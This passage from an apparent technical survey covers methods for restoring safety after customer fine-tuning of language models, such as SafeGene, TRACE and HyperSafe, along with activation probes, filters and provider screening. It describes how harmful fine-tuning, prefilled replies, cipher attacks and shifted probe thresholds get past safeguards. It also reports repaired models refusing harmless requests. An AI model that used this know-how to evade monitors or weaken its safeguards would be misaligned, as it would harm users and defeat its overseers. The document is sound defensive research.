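ΔW_merged = α ΔW_cust + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

With α = 0.7, for example, a suspect layer keeps 70% of the customer's update and takes 30% of the safety adapter's. The provider trains the safety adapter once, on at most 2,500 safety examples, and can reuse it for every customer of that base model.

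In one test, the customer trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics. The share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE reduced it to 8.8%, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 15.1%. Mathematics accuracy was 78.5% with SafeMERGE and 78.2% without it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the harmful share fell from 22.1% to 10.1%.

The similarity test contributes a lot to this result. When Djuhera and colleagues chose the Llama layers by the distance between weights instead of their direction, mathematics accuracy dropped to 42.1%. The best threshold ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 across models, so a provider would need to tune it for each base model. The tests used only harmless customer data and included no manipulative prompts.

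### Antidote

Antidote removes weights instead of adding or projecting any. The provider runs harmful examples through the finished model and gives each weight w_j the score

score_j = average of |w_j| · ‖X_j‖

where X_j is the input that the weight multiplies. It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, 20% of them by default.

Pruning restores safety only modestly. *Antidote* reports that, for Llama2-7B trained on film reviews with 20% harmful data, pruning lowered the harmful score from 79.4% to 64.6% and task accuracy from 95.2% to 93.4%. The method ignores how the training was done, and the repaired model's harmful score stayed between 61% and 65% as the harmful share of the training file rose from 5% to 50%. Pruning did not help when the file was entirely harmless (52.9%, against 52.3% without it). Removing 25% of the weights lowered the harmful score to 57.0% but also lowered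 accuracy to 80.1%.

The pruned weights also do not seem to be specific to harmful behaviour. In a separate comparison, choosing which weights to prune by scoring them on harmful examples gave an average harmful score of 67.4%, compared with 68.5% when harmless examples were used. The formula does not exclude weights that matter for all kinds of text, and these score highly on harmful text too.

### Curvature-aware restoration

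Projection and pruning damage the customer's task when they change weights that the task depends on. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, measure this dependence and try to work around it. They want to make harmful answers less likely without raising the loss on the customer's examples by more than a small amount ε:

maximise L_harm(θ) subject to L_task(θ) ≤ L_task(θ_cust) + ε

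Their approximate solution is the weight change

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

where H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the customer's loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step short in directions where the customer's loss would rise quickly.

In a model with only two weights, let the customer's loss have curvatures of 100 and 1, and let the gradient of the harmful loss be (1, 1). A plain step of (1, 1) would raise the harmful loss by about 2 and the customer's loss by ½ × (100 + 1) = 50.5. The adjusted step, (0.01, 1), would raise the harmful loss by about 1.01 but the customer's loss by only about 0.5. In a real model H is too large to compute, so Bach and colleagues restrict it to the adapter's weights and approximate its inverse with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses successive gradients to estimate it.

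After one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 25.5% of 382 harmful requests from AdvBench. The repair reduced this to 3.0%, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA and 8.1% for SaLoRA, which constrains the customer's training run. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the repair reduced the share of harmful answers from 24.7% to 1.5%. It also made performance on Dolly slightly worse, raising the loss from 1.2 to 1.3 on Llama and from 1.2 to 1.4 on Qwen.

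The repair is weaker when an attacker chooses the first few tokens of the model's reply so that the reply cannot open with a refusal. Under this attack, the repaired Llama model gave harmful answers to 63.0% of requests, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the base model.

Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safety intact. Across six models, losses on individual harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning correlated at between 0.77 and 0.995, compared with at most 0.55 for everyday instructions. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that models still distinguish harmful requests after they stop refusing them. But a high correlation does not show that refusals survived, because several models became much more compliant while their correlation stayed above 0.99.

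Each fine-tuned model has its own curvature, so a provider with many customers has to repeat the calculation for every model, using both harmful examples and examples of that customer's task.

### How SafeGene works

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the work repeated for each customer. The provider learns a safety adapter once, from the difference between a safe model and a deliberately degraded copy, then adjusts only the adapter's strength for each customer.

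To make the degraded copy, they fine-tune the base model on 320 harmful examples. They then freeze the copy, attach a rank-64 adapter to it, and train the adapter to restore the base model's behaviour:

minimise L_refuse + L_match + ½ L_harmless

L_refuse is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. L_match measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities on those requests are from the base model's. L_harmless is the loss on ordinary examples, which keeps the adapter from damaging general ability. The degraded copy probably helps by giving the safety adapter more to correct, as the buffer does when training Buffer-and-Reinforce's second adapter.

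The next stage drops layers that seem unhelpful. For each layer, Wang and colleagues measure the average size of the internal activations on harmful prompts (μ_harm) and on harmless ones (μ_ok), with the whole safety adapter attached. The layer's score is

c = max(0, μ_harm − γ μ_ok)

where γ sets how much a strong response to harmless prompts counts against the layer. With γ = 1, a layer that averages 12 on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones scores 2, while a layer that averages 30 and 31 scores 0. The provider keeps the adapter in the 70% of layers with the highest scores. Because activations tend to be larger in later layers, a score based on raw differences may favour those layers for reasons unrelated to safety. It did work better than choosing 70% of the layers at random.

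Finally, the provider attaches the remaining layers of the adapter to a customer's finished model and fits one scale factor α for each layer:

W_served = W_cust + α ΔW_safe

Every factor α starts at 1, which leaves the safety adapter unchanged. The provider trains the factors on 64 harmful examples from its own safety data and 64 ordinary examples of the customer's task. Two small penalties keep the factors close to 1 and push unneeded ones towards 0.

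In a model with 32 layers, SafeGene would keep about 22 layers and fit only 22 numbers per customer. An ordinary rank-16 adapter on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of those layers would have 22 × 2 × 131,072 = 5,767,168 weights to train. The rank-64 safety adapter is four times that size, with about 23 million weights, but the provider trains it only once.

### SafeGene's results

Wang and colleagues tested five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. From each, they trained four customer models, one per task, on 9,000 examples each. The tasks were sorting news stories, classifying film reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four tasks and three sets of harmful prompts, with task accuracy in the last column.

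| Model | Before customer training | After customer training | With SafeGene | Task accuracy without → with SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 90.8% → 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% | 87.4% → 87.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | 87.8% → 87.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% | 93.4% → 94.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 91.0% → 90.3% |
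| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% | 90.1% → 90.1% |

On average, the repaired models were safer than the base models, mostly because of Qwen2.5-1.5B and GLM-4-9B. The other three ended within about four points of their base models. GLM-4-9B had lost almost no safety during fine-tuning, yet SafeGene still halved its attack success rate, so the adapter must do more than undo the damage from fine-tuning.

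The average accuracy also includes an outlier. GLM-4-9B gained 5.9 points on news sorting, reaching 95.7%, while no other model scored above 91.4% on that task. Without this result, SafeGene lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point on average, which few customers would notice.

A further comparison on Qwen2.5-7B used two of the three prompt sets. The attack success rate was 47.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 40.6% with Safe LoRA, 37.8% with SafeMERGE, 36.8% with SaLoRA and 33.8% with SafeGene. Only SafeGene brought the rate below the base model's 35.4% on the same prompts. SafeGene's lead was larger on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where its rate was 32.0% and that of the next best method, SafeMERGE, was 42.0%.

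The three-point lead over SaLoRA on the larger model is less certain. Wang and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings, but for SafeGene they kept 70% of the layers, the proportion that did best in an experiment on this model and one of the same prompt sets. Tuning Safe LoRA's threshold or SafeMERGE's blend in the same way might have narrowed the gap.

### The two judges

An average attack success rate of 28.4% means that Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on BeaverTails, still judged more than a quarter of the repaired models' answers harmful. Wang and colleagues also had a second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, label a sample of answers from Qwen2.5-7B. It labeled very few as harmful: 56 before customer training, 80 after it and 11 with SafeGene.

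Four customer models each answered the same 600 prompts, 200 from each of three sets, so the counts of 80 and 11 are out of 2,400 answers. The denominator for 56 is less clear, because the base model has no customer task and would need to answer the 600 prompts only once. If 56 were out of 600, the rate would be 9.3%, and customer training would have made the model much safer. But Wang and colleagues describe the change from 56 to 80 as an increase, so they probably counted the base model's answers once for each of the four tasks. This is consistent with 56 being divisible by four.

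| Qwen2.5-7B | Main judge | Second judge, out of 2,400 | Main judge's rate ÷ second judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before customer training | 31.7% | 2.3% | 14 |
| After customer training | 42.9% | 3.3% | 13 |
| With SafeGene | 32.5% | 0.5% | 71 |

At the main judge's rate, about 780 of 2,400 answers from the repaired models would be harmful, but the second judge found only 11. Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. By the main judge's count, SafeGene removed about a quarter of the harmful answers and left the model marginally less safe than the base model. The second judge's count gives a reduction of 86%, which makes the model far safer than the base model.

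Part of the gap probably arises because the two judges were given different inputs. Beaver-dam-7B evaluates a question together with its answer, but the second judge's instructions included only the answer. The reply "yes" is harmless by itself but may be harmful as an answer to a dangerous question. Models trained to sort stories or answer yes-or-no questions may well give many short replies, and the second judge would tend to miss the harmful ones.

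There is also good evidence that the main judge labels some harmless answers as harmful. It labelled 24.2% of the untouched Qwen2.5-7B model's answers to AdvBench prompts harmful. Bach and colleagues tested the instruction-trained version of the same model on most of the same prompts, using a different classifier and human review, and found that 0.0% of the answers were harmful. Differences in how the two teams generated the answers could explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it.

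Judges often disagree with each other. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges and found an agreement score of about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,442 human-verified samples of adversarial tests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they overstated how often attacks succeeded.

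If the main judge's false alarms are about equally common before and after the repair, the change in the share of answers it flags as harmful is more informative than the share itself. Customer training raised that share by 11.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, and SafeGene then lowered it by 10.4. This would be an almost complete repair, but the false-alarm assumption may be wrong, because SafeGene could change the style of the answers in ways that affect the judge. Both judges rated the repaired model safer than the unrepaired one. The true share of harmful answers could be anywhere between their two counts, and people would have to read a sample of the questions and answers to determine it.

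### When the customer's data is harmful

SafeGene's four customer tasks were narrow, with harmless data and short answers. The results therefore apply only to customers who weaken safety by accident, and they don't cover general instruction sets such as Alpaca. SafeGene's degraded copy learned from harmful examples, so the adapter might also help after harmful fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues did not report a test of this.

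Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, designed a reusable safety adapter for harmful data. Instead of one degraded copy, their method uses a model that keeps getting worse. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the model's own weights θ on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary ones, with the safety adapter switched off.
2. Freeze θ, switch the adapter on, and train it on refusals and ordinary examples.

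The adapter therefore has to restore refusals first in a slightly damaged model, then in increasingly damaged ones. TAR also trains against simulated attacks, but it changes the base model, while TRACE trains only the adapter. The provider later adds the same adapter, unchanged, to every customer's model.

The table gives the share of harmful answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after five passes of training that updated all its weights. SafeDelta is another method that removes safety-sensitive parts of the customer's update.

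| Customer's data | No defence | Safe LoRA | SafeDelta | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 82% | 82% | 82% | 0% |
| 500 harmful examples | 90% | 92% | 88% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 89% | 77% | 85% | 0% |
| Dialogue summaries with harmful examples | 89% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Database queries with harmful examples | 80% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Mathematics with harmful examples | 88% | 8% | 2% | 0% |

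The harmful examples came from different collections than the ones used to train the adapter, which makes the result more convincing. TRACE changed task accuracy by at most 1.7 points, but the accuracy tests, like those for Buffer-and-Reinforce, do not include harmless questions that sound dangerous. TRACE's advantage was clearest on purely harmful files, although three other methods also repaired the model almost completely after 100 examples. On mixed files, SafeDelta did about as well as TRACE.

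Safe LoRA's failure on purely harmful data contrasts with Hsu and colleagues' results. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and chose to project every layer after seeing how far harmful training had moved the adapter. A provider that uses one fixed threshold may not get the same protection.

### What "reusable" means

A reusable repair still depends on the base model. SafeGene's adapter consists of matrices made for particular layers, so it fits only models with the same architecture and matching places to attach it. Wang and colleagues describe it as reusable within a model family, but in their experiments they built a separate adapter for each of the five models and tested reuse across four tasks on one base model. A provider that releases a new base model should expect to build a new adapter.

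The methods also differ in how much work remains for each customer.

| Method | What the provider prepares once | What it does for each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Difference between weights before and after safety training | Tests each layer and projects some |
| SafeMERGE | The same difference and a safety adapter | Tests each layer and blends some |
| Antidote | A set of harmful examples | Scores all the weights and removes some |
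| Curvature-aware restoration | A set of harmful examples | Estimates curvature and updates the adapter |
| SafeGene | A safety adapter for selected layers | Fits one number per layer on 128 examples |
| TRACE | A safety adapter | Adds it |

SafeGene's adjustment for each customer makes little difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, leaving every α at 1 gave an average attack success rate of 36.0% on BeaverTails prompts, compared with 34.6% after fitting, and accuracy was about half a point lower. A provider could start by adding the adapter unchanged, which requires no examples from the customer, and fit the α values only if the finished model tested poorly.

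*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) disputes that a correction estimated once can work for every adapter, because safety and task ability may not be cleanly separable. Its method, NeWTral, is also a module trained in advance, and it needs no safety data when the provider applies it. *NeST* (2026) reuses the list of neurons that matter for safety in the base model, but lightly retrains those neurons in each customer's model. This improved safety in all ten fine-tuned models tested.

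In these experiments, the researchers mostly trained the customer models themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead used models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Han and Takahashi extracted a single direction associated with safety from the base model's activations and turned it into a rank-1 adapter without training. On eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning had lowered the average safety score by 4.9 points, and the adapter raised it by 8.5 points. The adapter did little to restore general knowledge and reasoning, which had fallen by 9.5 points.

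On models derived from Qwen3-1.7B, the same approach improved safety but caused more refusals of harmless requests and a larger loss of general ability. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their adapter would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Their results are encouraging for reuse across unfamiliar customer models, but a provider should test each repaired model for excessive refusals as well as harmful answers.

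## Attaching the safeguard when the model answers

Because repairs to the customer's model can cost task accuracy, a provider may prefer to leave the finished model alone and run a safety module beside it. The module gives each request x a score s(x), and the server compares the score with a threshold T:

reply = a fixed refusal if s(x) ≥ T, otherwise the customer's model's own answer

The customer's training can't change the safety module's weights because the module isn't attached during training. Only a host can ensure that the module is attached when the model answers, since anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run the model without it.

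### HyperSafe

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, give each customer's model its own module without training a new one each time. The module, a side network, is a small transformer with 12 layers that reads the model's activations while the model processes a request. The input to layer k of the side network is

u_k = μ_k · W_k h_k + (1 − μ_k) · v_k−1

Here h_k is the activation at a matching layer of the customer's model, W_k shrinks it to a quarter of its size, and v_k−1 is the output of the side network's previous layer. μ_k, a number between 0 and 1, sets how the two are mixed. After the last layer, the side network averages its activations over the request and converts the result into a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful), with a threshold of 0.5.

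A second network, the hypernetwork, produces the side network's weights in three steps:

1. The provider runs 50 ordinary prompts from the customer's task through the finished model.
2. At each layer, it averages the activations at the last token. Together these averages are the model's "fingerprint".
3. The hypernetwork converts the fingerprint into weights for the side network, which takes less than a minute on one GPU.

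Preparing the hypernetwork takes much longer. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on 22 harmless data sets, one at a time, and trained a side network for each resulting model. They trained each side network on about 7,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails and ordinary prompts from that model's data set. They then trained the hypernetwork to predict a working side network from a fingerprint. For testing, they held back four data sets at a time and trained the hypernetwork on the other 18.

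The table gives averages over the 12 held-back data sets. HEx-PHI is Qi and colleagues' set of harmful instructions.

| Model | Measure | Base model | After customer training | With HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful, BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| | Harmful, AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| | Harmful, HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| | Task accuracy | 47.7% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
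| Qwen2-7B | Harmful, BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| | Harmful, AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| | Harmful, HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |
| | Task accuracy | 53.4% | 73.0% | 72.8% |

No customer model had a harmful rate above 0.7% with the side network attached. Aliev and colleagues compared this with OneShot, which repairs the finished model by fine-tuning it on a single safety example. On Llama, OneShot was nearly as safe, but average task accuracy dropped to 54.0%.

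On Llama, two tasks lost much more than the average. News sorting accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6% and the Dolly score fell from 37.8% to 34.4%, while the other ten tasks lost about 0.2 points on average. A provider should therefore check each customer's task separately.

A more serious doubt is whether the side network learns to recognize harmful prompts or just prompts that don't belong to the customer's task. Its harmless examples all come from that task, and its harmful ones come from BeaverTails. If the task is sorting news, the two sets look completely different, and the side network could score almost perfectly by refusing anything that isn't a news story. The accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this, because their prompts come from the same task. This can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy on Alpaca's varied instructions fell by only 0.1 points. But the tests don't include harmless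 questions that sound dangerous or that fall outside the customer's task. Refusing such questions could be acceptable in a single-purpose tool but not in a general assistant.

All the customer data was harmless and all the harmful requests were plainly worded, so these results apply to careless customers, not hostile ones.

### Disentangled Safety Adapters

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar side network, but one trained for a particular model. This adapter reads the model's activations and, unlike a LoRA adapter, adds nothing to its weights. It can work as a filter or adjust the model's output.

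The table shows each filter's AUC with Qwen2.5-7B as the protected model. AUC is the probability that a filter scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1.

| Filter | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers | Factual errors in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, 25 million parameters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
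| Side network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate model, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The side network matched or beat a separate filter as large as the model, except with Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, where the large filter was slightly ahead, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.93 on both safety tests. The side network added less than 1% to the computation and about 5% to the running time, in code that Krishna and colleagues had not optimised for speed. The large filter doubles the computation. At an AUC of 0.93, the side network ranks about 7 in 100 pairs of harmful and harmless examples in the wrong order.

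The other form blends the model's logits with those of a safety module:

p = softmax[β z_model + (1 − β) z_safe]

Suppose the model gives the opening "Sure" a logit of 6 and "Sorry" a logit of 4, while the safety module gives them 2 and 8. At β = 0.5 the blended logits are 4 and 6, so "Sorry" becomes the more likely opening. The provider can change β at any time without retraining.

Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with no safety training. When the small module adjusted every reply, the best setting cut the StrongREJECT harm score by only 45% and lowered conversation quality on MT-Bench by 9%. The module worked much better when the filter switched it on only for suspicious requests. The harm score then fell from 0.58 to 0.04, the same as with ordinary safety training through a LoRA adapter. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.07 to 6.89, compared with 6.37 for the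 LoRA adapter. Together, the filter and the module added less than 2% to the computation.

A provider can also take the safer logits from a complete second model. This normally requires both models to share a vocabulary. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) removes this restriction by translating one model's logits into the other's tokens. A small judge model then picks the safest of several continuations. Cruder adjustments seem to reduce usefulness too much for the safety they add. *EnchTable* (2025) reports that, in tests on a coding task, restricting the choice of tokens or adding a fixed safety instruction improved safety moderately but made the model noticeably less useful.

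### When training shifts the activations

Krishna and colleagues trained and tested their modules on the same unchanged model. In a hosted service, the customer fine-tunes the model after the module is trained and before it is used. This may change the activations the module receives, even though the module's own weights stay fixed.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes on two base models, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of the models. After the models were trained with LoRA adapters, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC, and 14% fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal data degraded most. New probes fitted to the updated activations recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still there but no longer lay along the old probes' directions. *SaLoRA* reports a similar loss for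 a Llama 2 chat model, where accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer.

These results seem to contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that probes still detect harmful requests in all 138 fine-tuned models. Much of the difference probably comes from which token the probes read. Duan's probes read the last token before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues found that, in models whose refusals had weakened, a frozen probe at that position missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% for a probe at the end of the request. A provider that wants a probe to keep working after a customer's fine-tuning should therefore place it at the end of the request.

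Even in the base models, the earlier probe, at the end of the request, flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from sources the probes had not seen. The later probe flagged 97% to 99% of them, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to sound harmful, compared with 1% to 6% for the earlier probe. Part of the near-perfect score on requests from familiar sources must come from features of those sources unrelated to harm.

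The threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks requests as well as before. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same, but many more harmless requests score above the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with another public version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%, while AUC never changed by more than 0.006. In one of the 18 comparisons, the rate at least halved, so the filter had become more permissive than intended.

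Both problems can be fixed with little effort. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and fed the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the method restores the probe's ranking more reliably than its threshold. Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 with another. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of their first group.

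A provider could reset the threshold for every new customer model by scoring a fixed set of prompts, but it should keep control of that set. With 1% harmful prompts mixed in, the threshold rose so far that the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

HyperSafe handles the shift by building a new side network from each model's fingerprint. The side networks also still worked after some further change to the model. Aliev and colleagues took four side networks generated for LoRA-trained models and attached them, unchanged, to versions that had all their weights trained on the same tasks. The average harmful rate fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. This is encouraging, but it raises the question of whether each customer needs a separate side network. Aliev and colleagues did not run the comparison that would answer it, which is to test one side network shared by every customer.

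There is less evidence about harmful training data. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a frozen probe still ranked requests well after harmful fine-tuning, but its threshold failed. Shire and Kim also let an attacker control the update directly. In three of five attempts, the attacker reduced detection of one category of harm without setting off the checks that use no labelled examples, though a check on labelled harmful prompts detected the change. Customers of a hosted service would probably find this harder, because they control the data but not the training objective. Even so, fine-tuning may weaken a safeguard without changing the safeguard's own weights.

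### A separate filter model

A filter that reads only text avoids the shift. Meta's Llama Guard models are the best-known examples. The provider runs one beside the customer's model to check the request, the answer or both, and blocks whatever it flags. The same filter serves every customer, so improving it protects all of them. But the provider has to run a second large model on every request. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, more than either model in the HyperSafe tests.

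Aliev and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of AdvBench prompts, 6.7% of HEx-PHI and 53.6% of BeaverTails, compared with 0.1% or less for HyperSafe on each. The comparison favors HyperSafe because its figures count only harmful answers, which excludes requests that its side network missed but the customer's model refused. Llama Guard's figures count every prompt it missed. With no filter, the fine-tuned Llama models answered 23.3% of AdvBench prompts harmfully. If they were equally likely to give harmful answers to the prompts that Llama Guard missed, the combined rate would be 6.5% × 23.3%, or about 1.5%. On BeaverTails it would be about 12%, a much larger gap, but HyperSafe had trained on other prompts from that collection.

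A text filter also has no access to how the customer's model interprets a request. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that probes detected over 99% of disguised harmful requests, with a low to moderate false alarm rate, and did better than a separate filter model. The researchers fitted these probes on several fine-tuned models, which may have made the probes less sensitive to shifts from fine-tuning than a probe fitted only on the base model.

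A host that keeps customer adapters separate could also switch the adapter off, run the request through the base model once, and apply the probe there, since the probe was trained on base-model activations. Like a text filter, however, this check would miss anything that only the customer's model had been trained to interpret.

Some harmful requests get past both kinds of filter. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested harmful requests reworded to be persuasive and found 366 that Llama-3-8B answered and neither an activation monitor nor Llama Guard 3 flagged. The count was 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B. Checking the answer as well gives the provider another chance to catch these, but the provider must then either hold the text back until the check is done or cut off an answer the customer has already begun to read.

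It makes sense to combine a probe with a separate filter because they tend to fail on different inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that their errors were more independent than those of two separate filters. The system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4, uses the probe as a first stage before a small filter model. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the pair withstood attacks better than the small filter alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. All the systems compared were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. However, the probe read a model whose weights stayed fixed, so a host that offers fine-tuning would have to recheck the probe's threshold for every customer.

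## Checking the customer's data and the finished model

Before serving a fine-tuned model, the provider can screen the customer's training file and reject it, and can test the trained model and withhold it if it fails. OpenAI and Microsoft both run such checks automatically, though OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to new jobs. A filter that runs when the model answers, by contrast, has to check every request for as long as the customer uses the model.

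### From upload to deployment

The provider first screens the customer's training file. According to an error message that customers quote in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, OpenAI rejects a file if too many examples violate its usage policies or if the file is meant to produce outputs that violate them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar screen for models in the GPT-4 family. The screen checks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a set severity level, the job fails before training starts, and the customer receives a message naming the kinds of harm found.

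If the file passes, the provider trains the model and then tests it. OpenAI tests 13 categories, which include threats, hate, instructions for self-harm, advice on committing crimes, propaganda and the release of sensitive data. Each category c has its own threshold T_c, so the rule has the form

block the model if, for any c, examples failed ÷ examples tested > T_c

OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds. When a model fails, the customer learns which categories it failed and can retrain with different data. Microsoft's test simulates a conversation with the finished model and looks for the same four kinds of harm as its data screen. Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed, and does not charge for a job that fails the data screen or the model test.

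Microsoft's four categories cover violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, so a model that produces instructions for committing fraud could pass. OpenAI's list includes such instructions under illicit advice.

A customer posted the event log of an OpenAI fine-tuning job in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Validating the files took seven seconds, training took 47 minutes, and the moderation evaluation began as soon as the new model existed. OpenAI also saves a usable copy of the model at the end of each of the last three passes through the data. A provider that offers such copies should test them too, since an earlier copy can fail the evaluation even if the final one passes.

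### Complaints about blocked jobs

Customers of both companies have complained that these checks block harmless work. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one customer reports that a version of GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned to turn questions about data into analysis plans, had started to fail OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same random seed and settings, and the new model failed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying.

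The test itself was probably at fault. Almost the same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where customers had posted error messages from the evaluation software. The person who replied had no further details to share, and a customer later reported the same error again. The evaluation broke down in February 2026 and again later that year, according to *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*.

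If the provider could not test a model, holding it back is the safe choice. But the provider should tell customers that its own test failed, because otherwise they waste time looking for a fault in their data. Two customers in the February thread tried several completely different datasets and got the same error each time.

Even when a test works properly, the same model can pass it once and fail it the next time. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 4% of prompts on average, and the provider blocks any model that fails more than 5 of 100 test prompts. The provider would then block this model about one time in five by chance. Training adds more variation because its result depends on the random seed. A provider could reduce the problem by retesting models near the threshold on more prompts.

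Customers also complain about the data screens. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer describes submitting two jobs at the same time, with data that differed only in whether the standing instructions were labelled "system" or "developer". One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other. Customers who try to clean their files often cannot find out what to remove. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* ran a rejected file through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict setting, and the tool flagged nothing. Another removed the 17 of 900 examples that the tool had flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file. Cohen (2024) reports the same trouble with Microsoft's screen in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. The data included dialogue from films and television, and the error message did not identify the offending rows.

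A provider has reason to say little about a rejection, since a list of rejected lines would help a hostile customer as much as an honest one. But honest customers lose time and sometimes worry about money. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* (2026), thomas11 complained that OpenAI had blocked a $500 job for harassment, although the data taught a small programming language. OpenAI apologised and asked for a support request, and its support system told the customer that OpenAI had never charged for the failed job.

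We can't estimate from these complaints how often the checks are wrong, because customers whose jobs pass have little reason to write to a forum and outsiders can't inspect the files. But the complaints show a recurring difficulty for customers who need harmful text for a legitimate purpose. One was an academic who wanted to classify political discourse, some of it crude. Another, Ayala (2025), describes in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* needing violent examples to train a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organisation to adjust the content filters for deployed models, but the data screen still stopped the job.

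The provider could screen such data more fairly by judging each answer in the context of its message, so that a harmful message alone would not count against the file. The fine-tuning loss covers only the answers. If the user's message is a threat and the answer is the label "violent", the model learns to recognise threats but is not directly trained to write them.

The same change would help customers who add refusals to their data so that their model passes the test. A commenter in the February thread warns that OpenAI's initial scan can reject a file because it contains refusals, presumably because each one is paired with a harmful request. A provider could also avoid this conflict by adding the refusals itself after the scan, as in SafeInstruct.

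### Files that look harmless

The screens also miss files that do real damage. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that checks on single examples have basic limits.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight hostile training files through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one file, 1% of the examples were hostile and the rest came from HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary questions and answers. The tool flagged about a tenth of the HelpSteer examples, including a passage that reflected on death, but none of the hostile ones.

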